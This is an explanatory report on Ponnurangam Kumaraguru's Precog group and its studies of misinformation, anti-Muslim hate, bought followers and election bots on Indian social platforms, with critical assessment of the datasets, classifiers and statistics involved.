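# Ponnurangam Kumaraguru's research on misinformation, hate speech and abuse on Indian social platforms

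## Kumaraguru, the Precog group and the platforms they study

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, widely known as PK, is a professor of computer science at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) in Hyderabad, India. He leads Precog, a research group that studies harmful content and behaviour on social platforms, including false stories, hate speech, abuse, bought followers and bots (accounts run wholly or partly by software). Much of the group's material comes from India, where people often mix two languages when they write, while standard text-analysis tools are designed for one.

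### From phishing to social platforms

Kumaraguru grew up in Chennai and worked for a company called SlashSupport before joining IIIT Hyderabad as a research scientist, according to *Meet Prof. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru “PK”* (Jain, 2022), a profile for RBCDSAI, a data-science and AI centre at IIT Madras. In Hyderabad he met Raj Reddy, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, where Kumaraguru began a doctorate in autumn 2004. He studied phishing, in which fraudsters send messages that appear to come from a bank or an employer to trick people into handing over passwords. PhishGuru, the system in his 2009 thesis, taught people about these attacks. A biography accompanying one of his later talks credits the research with helping to create Wombat Security Technologies, a start-up that was sold in March 2018 for 225 million US dollars.

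By then he had long since left for a post at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT-Delhi), where he named his laboratory Precog, after the film *Minority Report*. Precog's news page dates the group's founding to January 2011. By November 2022 Kumaraguru had moved to IIIT Hyderabad, where he continued the same work. Members of the ACM India Council, the Indian arm of the Association for Computing Machinery, elected him vice-president in July 2024, and the Indian National Academy of Engineering made him a fellow in September 2025, as Precog reported.

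Precog's *Publications* list, which runs from 2005 to 2026 and includes Kumaraguru's work before the group existed, shows how the group's subjects changed. It begins with interviews about privacy in India and moves on to phishing, including a 2007 game that taught players to avoid fraudulent messages. A paper on hate videos on YouTube appeared in 2010, followed by work on spam text messages in 2011 and phishing on Twitter in 2012. During this period the group also began to study what people post during emergencies, starting with the 2011 Mumbai blasts. In 2013 it published work on fake images of Hurricane Sandy and false content about the Boston Marathon bombing. TweetCred, a system that rated the credibility of tweets in real time, followed in 2014. Later papers examined the market for Twitter followers (2015) and fake Instagram likes (2018).

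The group began studying Indian languages and elections regularly only around 2018. That year it published research on Hindi-English tweets, followed in 2019 by research on abuse in mixed-language posts. In 2020 it published on bots in the 2019 general election, and in 2021 on hostility to Muslims during the Covid-19 outbreak. In 2022 it published a study of the protests over India's Citizenship Amendment Act and two collections built from fact-checks, articles in which journalists investigate a circulating claim and give a verdict.

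Precog's focus has since shifted again. Of the seven papers on the list for 2026, six concern language models or AI assistants and agents, and none has misinformation, hate speech or an election in its title. One of them, TAMAS, is a dataset of attacks on teams of language-model agents. In 2025 the group was still producing papers on toxic memes and on emotions in Indian election posts, and doctoral theses on political polarisation and on mixed-language text. But a recent biography of Kumaraguru at IndiaBioscience lists responsible and safe AI first among his group's interests. Most of Precog's findings about Indian platforms therefore date from before 2025 and concern services that have since changed, including Twitter (now X), the one it studied most.

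### The problem as he described it in 2019

Kumaraguru gave his fullest account of the field in *The Positive and Negative Effects of Social Media in India*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* written with Niloy Ganguly, a computer scientist at IIT Kharagpur. Ganguly and Kumaraguru (2019) surveyed Indian research for a general readership of computer scientists. They credited the platforms with better digital literacy, closer contact between people, more content in local languages and a faster flow of information in a crisis. The harms they listed were false information, hate, spam, phishing, the public shaming of individuals and groups, and a loss of social skills. They noted that even natural disasters prompt posts attacking particular religious communities, and that these posts damage law and order when the authorities are least able to deal with it.

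The article lists three causes: phones and related technology are new to many users, literacy is low, and mobile data has become cheap. It calls these "negative impacts" of social media, but they make sense only as reasons for the impacts. None is specific to one platform or party. Together they suggest that a very large number of people came online quickly, with little practice in judging what they read there, though the article does not test this explanation.

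In the article's strongest claim, Ganguly and Kumaraguru wrote that companies, political parties and individuals constantly manipulate the platforms "in the garb of spontaneity" to produce trending topics, and so control what people discuss. A list of trending topics is supposed to reflect what many users have independently chosen to talk about. If a party can get enough accounts to post the same phrase at the same hour, the phrase enters the list, and readers may mistake it for public opinion. The article contains no count or reference to support the claim, so it is an informed judgement. Precog's studies of bots and bought followers are relevant to parts of it.

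The user figures in the article date from 2019 and are not a guide to current use. India then had 462 million internet users. More than 250 million people used Facebook and 200 million used WhatsApp, the most in any country, while LinkedIn had over 42 million users and Twitter over 23 million. IIIT Hyderabad's *2019 Elections* (2019) cites a higher figure from the telecoms regulator, 560 million in September 2018, but this counts internet connections rather than people. About 96% of those connections were on mobile phones.

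WhatsApp had almost nine times as many Indian users as Twitter, yet more than twenty titles on Precog's publication list contain the word Twitter and none contains WhatsApp. This is because anyone could collect tweets, whereas WhatsApp carries private messages between individuals and within closed groups. Radhika Krishnan, a scholar of politics at IIIT Hyderabad who worked with Kumaraguru on the 2019 election, said in the institute's article that WhatsApp data would allow excellent electoral prediction, but that she would not want to use it even if she could, for reasons of privacy. Findings about Indian Twitter therefore describe a small and unusually public part of Indian online life, and Krishnan conceded that a vocal few on Twitter can give the impression of speaking for the whole nation.

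### What he has asked of users, platforms and the state

Kumaraguru's public remarks on remedies come mainly from 2018 and 2019, when mobs in several states attacked and killed people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. In July 2018 he described a planned app to the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle (*This app can flag fake news on WhatsApp*). People would forward messages to a phone number, and his team would look for features the false ones shared, such as an image, a link or certain words. The app would then mark a new message green if it seemed legitimate, red if it was fake and yellow if the software could not classify it. He expected the app to be ready within a couple of months, and by the following year the group had a tool called WhatsFarzi (*farzi* is Hindi for "fake").

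He also told the newspaper that a forwarded message has a high probability of being fake. That rule of thumb may help a cautious reader, but it would be a poor rule for software because people also forward greetings, school notices and accurate news.

Kumaraguru said more about why people spread false stories in an undated interview from his years at IIIT-Delhi, Heikkilä's *Fake News plagues India's WhatsApp users*. People have always loved gossip, he said, and only the platforms have changed. Some people spread false stories for money, for website traffic, out of malice or to pass the time, while others are well-meaning, worried relatives. He said that phones and data had become cheap within about five years, and that people had not had time to learn to deal with all the information that reached them. He proposed a tool that would teach users why the software had flagged a message as fake,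 so that over time they could make the judgement themselves. PhishGuru had taken much the same approach to fraudulent email a decade earlier.

Before the 2019 general election he turned to fake popularity. In the IIIT Hyderabad article he described companies that sell a thousand or so followers who stay for three years. He wanted to build a tool for Twitter that would show a politician's follower count next to a count adjusted for bots, much as ReviewMeta recalculates Amazon product ratings after looking for suspicious reviews. The same article reports his view that doctored content plays a huge role in influencing voters, but it also quotes him as admitting, "I don't know the impact of such data on the man on the ground." The admission is more reliable, because counting bots and false posts does not show whether they changed anyone's vote. He looked to colleagues in the humanities for help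 with that question.

In the abstract of his August 2019 talk, *Fake Content, Manipulated Accounts, Chatbots, and Kill Files on Social Media*, Kumaraguru (2019) called for more measurement of security and privacy on social media and for systems that work at full scale in the real world. All these proposals concern research, software and user education, and none involves a new law or a legal duty on the platforms. Heikkilä reports that India's central government demanded that WhatsApp design a digital-literacy programme, but the interview does not include Kumaraguru's opinion of the demand.

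### Code-mixed text

Code-mixed text, which some papers call code-switched, combines two languages in one utterance. The title of a 2025 doctoral thesis by Precog member Prashant Kodali includes an example, "Computationally Code-Mixing Bahut Challenging Hai", which means "Computationally, code-mixing is very challenging." *Bahut* is Hindi for "very" and *hai* is Hindi for "is". The content words are mostly English, but the word order is Hindi, with the verb at the end. Hindi words written in Roman letters have no fixed spelling in everyday use, so *bahut* also appears as *bahot* or *bohot*.

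A program trained only on English will find two unknown words in that sentence, and one trained on Hindi newspapers, which use the Devanagari script, may recognise none of it. Ganguly and Kumaraguru criticised two common approaches to such mixed text. Some tools treat the mixture as noise and lose its meaning. Others treat it as a new language, "Hinglish", and miss the regular way speakers combine the grammars of Hindi and English.

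Their warning about studying only the dominant language, usually English, also rests on the observation that bilingual people choose their language according to the topic and how they feel about it. If a group of users argued about tax policy in English and traded insults in Hindi, researchers who studied only the English posts would see a civil debate. Collecting more English posts would make the researchers more confident in this conclusion but would not correct it, because the missing Hindi posts differ systematically from the English ones.

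It is also hard to define good code-mixed text. In *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, Kodali, Goel, Asapu and colleagues (2025) collected people's judgements of how acceptable 16,642 English-Hindi sentences were, some taken from social media and some generated by software. Researchers often select or compare such sentences with simple formulas, such as a count of the points where the language switches, but these formulas correlated only weakly with the human judgements. A set of training sentences can therefore score well on the formulas and still contain sentences that a bilingual reader would find odd. Multilingual language models predicted the judgements better once the team had adapted them to the task. Models trained only on English-Hindi judgements also beat random guessing, a weak baseline, on English-Telugu sentences.

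### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

Much of Precog's work on abuse and false news relies on classifiers, software that learns from labelled examples to sort new posts into categories. People read a few thousand posts and label each one, for instance as hateful or not hateful. The researchers set some of these posts aside and train the software on the rest, which adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. They then compare its answers on the posts they set aside with the human labels.

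Take an invented test of 100 posts, of which 20 are hateful. The software flags 25 posts, and 15 of those flags are correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 15 | 5 |
| Not hateful | 10 | 70 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the software catches, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. There is a trade-off between the two, since software that flags more posts will catch more hate but also wrongly flag more non-hateful posts. Accuracy, the share of all posts sorted correctly, is 85%.

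That last figure makes the software look better than it is. A program that never flagged anything would be right about all 80 harmless posts and so reach 80% accuracy without catching any hateful ones. Many papers therefore report macro F1. The F1 score of a category is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. It stays low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.67 for the hateful posts and 0.90 for the others. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.785, and it gives the small category the same weight as the large one. The program that never flags anything scores 0 on hateful posts and 0.89 on the rest, for a macro F1 of 0.44.

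Ganguly and Kumaraguru mention a Precog classifier that recognised dangerous selfies with 98% accuracy, but they do not say what share of the test images were dangerous. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without that share.

Human labellers disagree too, over sarcasm or over whether an insult is aimed at a person or a whole community. Papers therefore usually report annotator agreement as a kappa score, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two people who each marked 20 of the 100 posts as hateful at random would still agree on about 68 of them, but their kappa would be about 0.

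## Misinformation on WhatsApp and elsewhere: fact-checks, software and interviews

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the phones in a chat can decrypt them, and it has no public feed for researchers to search. A rumour can pass through thousands of family groups without leaving anything an outsider can count. *FakeNewsIndia* (Dhawan, Bhalla and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of at least 31 deaths in the mob attacks that WhatsApp rumours fuelled in 2017 and 2018.

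Researchers studying misinformation on WhatsApp have to rely on what users share outside their chats. Users send some messages to journalists, who publish fact-checks, or to a checking service. Other messages appear on Twitter or Facebook, and people often tell interviewers why they forward things. Kumaraguru and his co-authors have used fact-checks and interviews, and have built software meant to recognise a false post from its words and pictures.

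### A collection of Indian fact-checks

The preprint *Factorization of Fact-Checks for Low Resource Indian Languages* (Singhal, Shah and Kumaraguru, 2021) introduced FactDRIL, a collection of 22,435 fact-checking articles. The three researchers published a revised account, *FactDrill*, at a conference in 2022. Shivangi Singhal was then a doctoral student at IIIT-Delhi, supervised by Rajiv Ratn Shah and Kumaraguru.

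The researchers took articles from 11 Indian websites certified by the International Fact-Checking Network, which is part of the Poynter Institute. Outside assessors judge each applicant to the network on 31 criteria, and it generally rejects organisations that appear to be influenced by a government or party. Between December 2019 and June 2020, a program copied articles from the sites once a day. The oldest dated from 2013.

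Hired annotators then removed articles that did not debunk anything, such as weekly round-ups, general explainers and checks of claims that had proved true. They also split each remaining article into the false claim and the investigation of it. They did this by hand in the preprint, but in the published version they corrected an initial split produced by a keyword search.

In one example, a tweet included a photograph of a banner in which the Indo-Tibetan Border Police seemed to urge people not to buy Chinese goods for Diwali. Fact-checkers ran a reverse image search and found the original banner on a Facebook page from October 2017. The banner was from another organisation, Swadeshi Jagran Manch, and someone had pasted in the name of the force. A police spokesman confirmed that the force had made no such appeal. Earlier collections such as LIAR, which covers American politics, included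 the verdict and a short justification but not these steps. Recording the steps in a separate field lets researchers study how journalists reach a verdict and which parts of the work software might take over.

The collection has 9,058 articles in English, 5,155 in Hindi and 8,222 in eleven other languages, mostly Bangla, Malayalam, Urdu and Marathi. Those eleven languages together have about 60% more articles than Hindi. Singhal and colleagues gave the figure as 37% in the preprint, which is how many fewer articles Hindi has than the other eleven combined. They left the figure out of the published version.

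They describe all 13 languages as spoken in India, but two, Sinhala and Burmese, are the main languages of Sri Lanka and Myanmar, so some articles may concern other countries. Gujarati, sixth in their ranking of India's most spoken languages, is missing, although three of the sites publish in it.

Two annotators read each English and Hindi article. Their agreement varied widely from site to site, as these examples show.

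| Site and language | Articles | Divided the same way | Agreement on whether to keep the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Crescendo, English | 256 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Vishvas News, Hindi | 1,369 | 98% | 0.90 |
| Alt News, English | 2,058 | 78% | 0.48 |
| News Mobile, English | 1,543 | 71% | 0.29 |
| Boom, English | 909 | 42% | 0.66 |
| FactChecker, English | 156 | 31% | 0.15 |

The last column gives kappa scores or, where the annotators agreed almost completely, a related measure. Kappa can be very low when nearly every item belongs in one category, so News Mobile's 0.29 may exaggerate the disagreement. The percentages do not have this problem. The two annotators divided fewer than a third of the FactChecker articles in the same way, so the investigation field is least reliable there. The team had only one annotator for each regional-language article, so it could not measure agreement on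 them. These articles make up more than a third of the collection and are in the languages the preprint was meant to cover.

### What fact-checkers chose to check

A false story enters FactDrill only if somebody notices it, a journalist decides to check it and a certified site publishes the result. A false cure that circulates only in Assamese family groups is unlikely to be included. The annotators also removed every claim that had proved true, which left no true claims to compare with the false ones. Researchers cannot use the collection to estimate what share of Indian posts is false, or whether that share is rising.

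Singhal and colleagues draw some conclusions that go further than a collection of fact-checking articles allows. They found more articles about politics than about anything else, followed by coronavirus, health and religion, and concluded that politics is the main subject of fake news in every language. But fact-checkers may just watch politics most closely. They also treat the growing number of articles, which peaked in 2019, as a steady increase in the production of fake news, which they describe as spreading from English to other languages in 2017 and 2018.

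But the sites were new. Boom began fact-checking in November 2016, Alt News in February 2017 and Fact Crescendo, which covers more languages than any other site in the collection, in July 2018. More fact-checkers would produce more fact-checks even if the amount of misinformation stayed the same.

Singhal and her co-authors suggest bias among fact-checkers as a subject for later research. The paper describes the dataset as publicly available, but anyone who takes up the subject must first request the files through the *FactDrill* (2022) entry on the research repository Zenodo and meet its conditions.

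To estimate how much of the traffic is false, researchers need a sample of messages not selected for being false. Kiran Garimella and Dean Eckles came closer to such a sample in *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups* (2020). They collected images from politically oriented WhatsApp groups in India before the 2019 election and labelled samples of them. About 13% of the shared images were known misinformation. The true share may be higher, since this figure excludes false images that no one had yet debunked. The figure also covers only political groups that outsiders could join, and family chats may differ a good deal.

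Tiplines, phone numbers to which people send messages they want checked, are another source of data. In *Tiplines to Uncover Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, Ashkan Kazemi and colleagues (2022) compared submissions to a WhatsApp tipline during the same election with messages in large public groups. The tipline captured the most popular content well, and often received it before it appeared in those groups. Tiplines can therefore help fact-checkers find a rumour early, but they cannot measure how common it is, because people mostly submit what they already doubt.

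### Measuring how far a false post travelled

Dhawan and colleagues built FakeNewsIndia, the second collection from 2022, to measure the reach of false stories. They gathered 4,803 English-language reports from June 2016 to December 2019 from six fact-checking sites: Times of India, India Today, AFP, OpIndia, Alt News and Factly. They selected the sites by web traffic and did not require certification. They concede that some of the reports are opinion. In one, OpIndia objected that a former diplomat's tweet belittled the prime minister.

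The reports contained links to 5,031 tweets and 866 YouTube videos, and the team collected figures on how users had responded to them. For YouTube, the engagement rate was:

(views + likes + comments) ÷ (dislikes + the channel's subscribers)

The Twitter version divided retweets and likes by a total made up mainly of the account's followers and the accounts it followed. WhatsApp messages have no public address or view count, so the team could not include them. WhatsApp appears in the data mostly as images under "other" platforms, even though those platforms were among the most common carriers of the stories.

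A second measure, the likes ratio, is harder to interpret:

−log((likes + 1) ÷ (days online + the highest number of likes in the dataset))

If the fraction's denominator is 100,000 and the logarithm is base 10, a video with 9 likes scores 4 and one with 9,999 likes scores 1, so more likes produce a lower score. Yet Dhawan and colleagues put the videos with the highest scores in the "high" group and describe them as highly liked. Either the printed formula is wrong or the labels are reversed.

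The team divided the posts into three equal groups, low, medium and high, and trained software to predict the group from features such as a video's length and the number of people and organisations named in its title. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. On YouTube the software was right 92% of the time for the likes ratio and 86% for engagement, but on Twitter only 37% and 41%. The YouTube results need confirmation on new videos, because no single set of features gave more than 47% accuracy and the team does not explain why combining them helped so much.

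A more basic problem is that some of the links lead to the false post and others to evidence against it, as the paper acknowledges. The engagement figures may therefore include engagement with corrections, so fact-checkers could not rely on these predictions to decide which rumour to tackle first.

### Software that reads words and pictures

Fact-checking a single post can take hours, and many false posts combine a picture with a caption. Singhal, Shah and colleagues (2019) built SpotFake to classify such posts automatically. It uses two existing neural networks. BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, turns the text into 768 numbers, and VGG-19, an image-recognition network, turns the picture into 4,096. Further layers reduce each list to 32 numbers. SpotFake then joins the two lists, and a final classifier labels the post real or fake.

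The team tested SpotFake on posts drawn from two non-Indian collections, one of about 17,000 tweets about events around the world and the other of about 9,500 posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform. They discarded posts with missing images, which removed almost a fifth of the tweets. SpotFake correctly classified 77.8% of the test tweets and 89.2% of the Weibo posts. The paper reports gains of 3.27 and 6.83 percentage points over earlier systems, but the Weibo comparison doesn't use the best earlier system. Against that system, the gain was 6.53 points.

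The detailed results in Singhal's doctoral thesis, *Identify, Inspect and Intervene Multimodal Fake News* (2023), are less encouraging. SpotFake caught 90% of the fake tweets but labelled 39% of the real ones fake. On Weibo, it caught 96% of the fake posts but labelled 34% of the real ones fake. These Weibo figures are consistent with 89.2% accuracy only if roughly three-quarters of the test posts were fake, although the full collection is almost evenly split. A program that labelled every post fake would then have been right about 77% of the time.

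SpotFake also cannot check facts. The tweets include a real photograph of two Vietnamese siblings that users passed off as a scene from the 2015 earthquake in Nepal. Nothing in the picture shows that the claim is false. A fact-checker would search for the original, but SpotFake can only learn which kinds of words and pictures tended to be labelled "fake" in its training data.

Later versions changed how the software combines its inputs. SpotFake+ (2020) analysed full-length articles from two American collections, one of political stories and one of celebrity gossip. Adding pictures raised accuracy on the political stories from 74.0% to 84.6%. On the gossip stories, it raised accuracy by less than two percentage points over the best text-only version, and an older system did slightly better. GAME-ON, which Precog lists among its 2024 publications, combines text and images with a graph attention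 network, a neural network that treats pieces of data as linked points and learns how much weight to give each link.

In the same thesis, Singhal examined whether classifiers with such high scores were really detecting fake stories. She trained a text classifier on the two American collections and looked for phrases that occurred only in real or only in fake stories. For gossip stories, the strongest phrases included "excerpt read online" in real ones and "visit source" and "content accuracy" in fake ones. These look like leftover website text and have nothing to do with whether a celebrity story is true.

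Singhal then damaged the data in several ways. Removing many of the words hardly changed the results. When she shuffled the labels at random and retrained the software, it should have had nothing to learn, yet its F1 score on the gossip stories fell only from 0.93 to 0.88. This is probably partly because about three-quarters of those stories are real, so a program that always answered "real" would score about 0.86. She took the falls in performance as evidence that the software depends on cues in the data, and concluded that detection from text and images is "far from solved".

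Garimella and Eckles found a related weakness in their software. It could predict which viral images on Indian WhatsApp were misinformation, but it became unreliable as the content changed. A detector trained on election rumours may therefore be of little help with later rumours about a vaccine.

### Tools for ordinary users

Software can find the posts by itself on open platforms. Precog's 2014 browser extension, TweetCred, displayed a credibility score beside each tweet. In three months, 1,127 people used it, and it scored about 5.4 million tweets. The score estimated how believable a reader would find a tweet, not whether it was true. Facebook Inspector, a browser extension from 2017, looked for malicious posts on Facebook.

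WhatsFarzi could not work this way and depended on users to forward suspicious messages. The tool's name does not appear in any title on Precog's publication list. Without a published test, outsiders cannot tell how often its verdicts were right or how many people used it.

SachBoloPls ("Speak the truth, please"), a Twitter bot that Singhal first showed in 2020, matched tweets to existing fact-checks and did not assess new claims. She had noticed that many false stories in India were old ones that fact-checkers had already debunked. When a user tagged the bot under a tweet, it compared the tweet's words with the titles and tags of Indian fact-checks, and its image with the images in those articles. A program added new fact-checks every twelve hours. The bot replied with a link to the matching article or reported that it had found none.

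This service is more modest than SpotFake's, but the user can read the evidence and decide whether it applies. It works only if fact-checkers have already covered the story. Singhal proposed extending it to WhatsApp and regional languages, but FactDrill's uneven coverage of those languages would limit what it could find.

### Why people forward messages

All these tools rest on the assumption that people would stop sharing a story if they knew it was false. Kumaraguru and three co-authors explored this in *Building Sociality through Sharing* (Wason, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), interviewing 33 regular social media users in India aged 65 or over. The participants saw sharing news as a way to build and maintain social ties, and justified it on those grounds whether or not the news was true. They also judged information by the network it came from, so a message gained authority from the friends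 or relatives who had sent it. They admitted that they might be helping to spread misinformation, but felt strongly that someone must stop it because of the harm it could do.

A warning label could inform a person who trusted a cousin's message too readily, but it would matter less to someone who forwarded the message mainly to keep in touch with the cousin. The study had 33 participants, all regular users, so it can identify such motives but not show how common they are. It also had no younger group for comparison, so the motives may have little to do with age.

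Singhal's thesis includes a June 2018 online survey of a much younger group of 89 people, about 97% of them under 30. Nearly all said they cared whether the news they read was accurate, but only about a third both understood the term "fake news" and felt able to recognise it. About 90% thought that having both text and pictures made false news easier to detect. This was part of the case for SpotFake, though the figure measures their opinion, not how well they detected false news.

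Very few people named WhatsApp as a main source of news. Singhal contrasted this with the violence that WhatsApp rumours had caused and suggested that people misjudge their own behaviour online. Alternatively, they may not have thought of a message from a relative as news.

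## Hate, fake accounts and elections in data collected from platforms

Interviews and surveys depend on what people remember and choose to tell. Twitter's API, an interface that lets programs request data from its servers, gave researchers a record of what accounts had posted and when. Precog used it to track anti-Muslim hate during the pandemic and to look for fake popularity and bots. The group also collected data on most of the users of Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter.

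### Anti-Muslim tweets in early 2020

In March 2020, Tablighi Jamaat, an Islamic missionary movement, held a gathering in Delhi, and officials later traced many Covid-19 cases to it. People used hashtags such as #coronajihad to blame Muslims in general. Chandra, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *A Virus Has No Religion*, measured the reaction on Twitter.

CoronaBias is a dataset of 410,990 tweets about Covid-19, posted by 244,229 users from February to May 2020. The tweets come from a public collection, filtered to those in Roman script that contained terms connected with Muslims. The search terms included hostile ones ("muslimvirus"), friendly ones ("muslimsaviours") and neutral ones ("islam"). Users posted 161,780 of the tweets in April, more than twice as many as in March.

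Three annotators labelled 2,000 of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.812, and marked 1,051 as hateful. The team trained a classifier on these labels using BERT, the language model that SpotFake used for text. Its macro F1 averaged 0.853 (± 0.088) over five rounds of testing. The team then used the classifier to label the whole dataset.

To find the dates when the volume of hateful tweets shifted, the team used the PELT algorithm, which divides a series of daily counts into stretches, each with its own average and variability, at the points that best fit the data. Extra cuts always improve the fit a little, so PELT penalizes each one. The team lowered the penalty from 10 to 1 and noted the penalty at which each cut first appeared. A cut that appears under a high penalty marks a large shift.

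The first of the two highest-ranked shifts came on 31 March and 1 April, when news reports linked the Delhi gathering to the spread of the virus. Hateful tweets reached their four-month peak and, unusually, outnumbered other tweets. The second shift came on 26 April, just after Ramadan began, and followed a drop in hateful tweets.

The team used the counts to date the shifts, then looked for explanations in news from a 10-day window around each one. Windows around the seven listed shifts cover about half of the four months, and during a pandemic almost any window will contain some major event. For the shift on 12 April, the paper lists a lockdown extension on 14 April and a health ministry announcement on 18 April, both of which came after the shift. The link to the Delhi gathering is much stronger, because the dates match and many of the tweets are about the gathering.

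Chandra and colleagues also concluded that more significant offline events had more effect online. But they had ranked the events by the size of the online shift, so no other result was possible.

The share of hateful tweets in CoronaBias does not measure the share on Indian Twitter, because of how its filters selected tweets. None of the filters limited the sample to tweets from India, and one prominent topic was China's treatment of Uyghur Muslims. The script filter removed Hindi in Devanagari and everything in Urdu script, the gap Kumaraguru had warned about in 2019. The keyword filter captured tweets with known hostile hashtags but missed hostile tweets that used only unlisted nicknames.

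The team also trained a separate model of word meanings for each month. The similarity score for "Muslim" and "virus" rose from 0.275 in March to 0.329 in April, which the team took as a sign of rising Islamophobia. But the score for "Muslim" and "people" rose more, from 0.224 to 0.389, so much of the first increase may have nothing to do with the virus. One possible cause is that the April model had far more text to learn from.

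### How classifier errors change the counts

A classifier that is right 85% of the time can still give a misleading total. Suppose that 20 of every 100 tweets are hateful and that the software sorts 85% of each class correctly. It catches 17 of the hateful tweets but also flags 12 of the 80 harmless ones. It therefore reports 29% hateful instead of 20%, and about four in ten of its flags are wrong. With these error rates:

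reported share = 0.15 + 0.70 × true share

If the true share doubled to 40%, the reported share would rise only to 43%. The software would overstate the level of hate and understate the increase. This makes the peak of 31 March more reliable than any overall percentage, as long as the error rates stayed about the same. They may not have, since the subjects of the tweets changed from month to month.

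These errors also affect the findings about users. The team grouped the 12,328 people with at least five tweets, about 5% of all users, by the share of their tweets that the software had flagged. For 2,669 of them, that share was at least half. If the errors were independent, about 16% of people who posted five harmless tweets would have two or more flagged, enough to put them in the middle group or higher.

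In the most hateful group, 8.6% of users had the word "Hindu" in their profile and 5.4% had "Nationalist". The paper concludes that people on the far right used religion as a symbol of patriotism. That may describe some of them, but at least 86% of the group used neither word. The finding that these users mostly followed one another is better supported, because the follower links came directly from Twitter.

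About 68.5% of the tweets contained a link. They linked most often to OpIndia, one of the six sources of FakeNewsIndia, with 9,483 links, followed by Al Jazeera with 4,032 and the BBC with 3,347. The team read the 50 most-shared articles from OpIndia and from the BBC, and judged about 66% of OpIndia's to be Islamophobic and none of the BBC's. The link counts do not separate approving shares from shares made to object to an article.

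### Bought followers and restored accounts

An account can also look more popular than it is. Some services sold a thousand Twitter followers for as little as three US dollars. Others were free, but customers had to give their password or install an app, which made them follow other customers. The followers in these schemes are real people, so a search for fake accounts will miss many of them.

In *The Follower Count Fallacy*, Aggarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried to identify customers of services that supply Twitter followers. They compared 38,791 users of six free services with 127,922 random Twitter users. Follower totals and tweet counts barely distinguished the two groups, but behaviour over time did. Many customers repeatedly unfollowed and re-followed the same accounts, one of them 27,038 times in a week.

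The team's method estimates how many followers an account should have. It describes each account by features that are harder to fake, such as how quickly it gains followers, and finds the most similar accounts in the random sample. It then averages their follower counts, giving closer matches more weight. If the displayed count differs from this estimate by more than 10%, the method flags the account.

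For 500 people known as topic experts, the estimate came within 100 of the displayed count 84.2% of the time. The method also flagged 98.62% of the known customers. The abstract calls this figure precision, but it is recall, so a program that flagged everyone would score 100%. The paper does not report how many honest accounts the method flagged. The number could be large, because an estimate off by 60 would pass the first test but still get an honest user with 500 followers flagged.

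The method did resist manipulation. The estimates for 50 dummy accounts barely changed when the team signed them up for the free services. A year later, Kumaraguru proposed showing politicians' follower counts beside corrected ones. This study does not show that the method would work for politicians, because the team left verified accounts out of the accuracy test and many prominent politicians had verified accounts. The sample was also not specific to India.

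The group also used Twitter's suspensions to study suspicious accounts. By 29 June 2019, Twitter had suspended 56,927 of the 2.2 million accounts in Precog's collection of tweets about that year's general election. Kapoor, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *I'll be back*, checked the suspended accounts again on 8 October and found 1,626 active, or just under 3%.

| | Normal | Suspended | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
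| Accounts | 100,000 | 55,301 | 1,626 |
| Opened in March or April 2019 | 7.9% | 47.6% | 11.5% |
| Only retweeted others | 48% | 70% | 35% |

The restored accounts looked more like normal accounts than like suspended ones, which would be consistent with Twitter having suspended them by mistake. Emotion and sentiment scores hardly differed among the three groups, so Kapoor and colleagues inferred that Twitter acted on account behaviour more than on content. But the scores covered only English tweets and measured moods such as anger or joy, so they could miss a politely worded threat that broke Twitter's rules.

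They also reported that restored accounts tweeted 53.95% less after suspension, while normal accounts tweeted slightly more. That figure is the estimated drop at 29 June, when the accounts were still suspended. The accounts returned at some unknown point before 8 October, so they could not post for part of the "post-restoration" period. The 688 restored accounts in this comparison posted about 1.08 million tweets in the first half of 2019 and 0.71 million in the second, a fall of about 35%, which still includes the weeks when they could not post.

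### Bots in the 2019 general election

In *Are Bots Humans?*, Hitkul, Gurjar and colleagues (2020) collected 45.6 million tweets about the election from 5 February to 25 June 2019 by tracking 3,698 hashtags. They then used Botometer, a tool that compares an account with labelled examples and scores it from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the account looks more like a bot.

The team obtained bot scores for 1,046,260 users. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would have classified about 22% of them as bots. The team considered that too error-prone, so it compared only the highest-scoring tenth, which it called bots, with the lowest-scoring tenth, which it called humans. Each group had 104,626 accounts. Because these sizes were fixed in advance, the comparison cannot show what share of election accounts were bots.

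The high-scoring accounts had a median age of 178 days, compared with 2,516 days for the low-scoring ones. About three-quarters of their posts came from Android phones, although automated accounts usually post through the API. They were busiest early in the morning and went quiet after 3 p.m., a pattern that resembled a working day. Hitkul and colleagues concluded that people working for "IT cells", the parties' online campaign teams, ran many of these accounts. Only 1.3% of the interactions between accounts in the study went from a low-scoring account to a high-scoring one, which the team interpreted as humans rejecting the bots.

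A simpler explanation is that many of the high-scoring accounts belonged to ordinary new users with Android phones. The paper includes no check of who owned them, and its text gives no time zone for the daily pattern. Twitter supplied times in Universal Time, which is five and a half hours behind Indian time. If the team did not convert them, 3 p.m. in the paper was 8:30 p.m. in India.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, give strong reasons to doubt the labels. They inspected 121 accounts that an American vaccine study had counted as bots and found that people ran 116 of them with no sign of automation. The other five used some automation but spread no vaccine disinformation. They also checked 109 high-scoring followers of German political parties and found no bots, so restricting the analysis to high scores may not solve the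 problem. A brand-new account with one tweet scored close to the maximum. The finding that India's "bots" were young may therefore come largely from the tool.

Botometer has done well in other tests. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) cites an earlier score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The paper also compared Botometer with Bot Sentinel, which looks for a wider range of bad accounts. The two detectors agreed on 61.93% of 2,661 accounts. Botometer classified 25.29% of accounts as bots and Bot Sentinel 26.53%, and at those rates they would agree on about 61.6% by chance. This would give a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.01.

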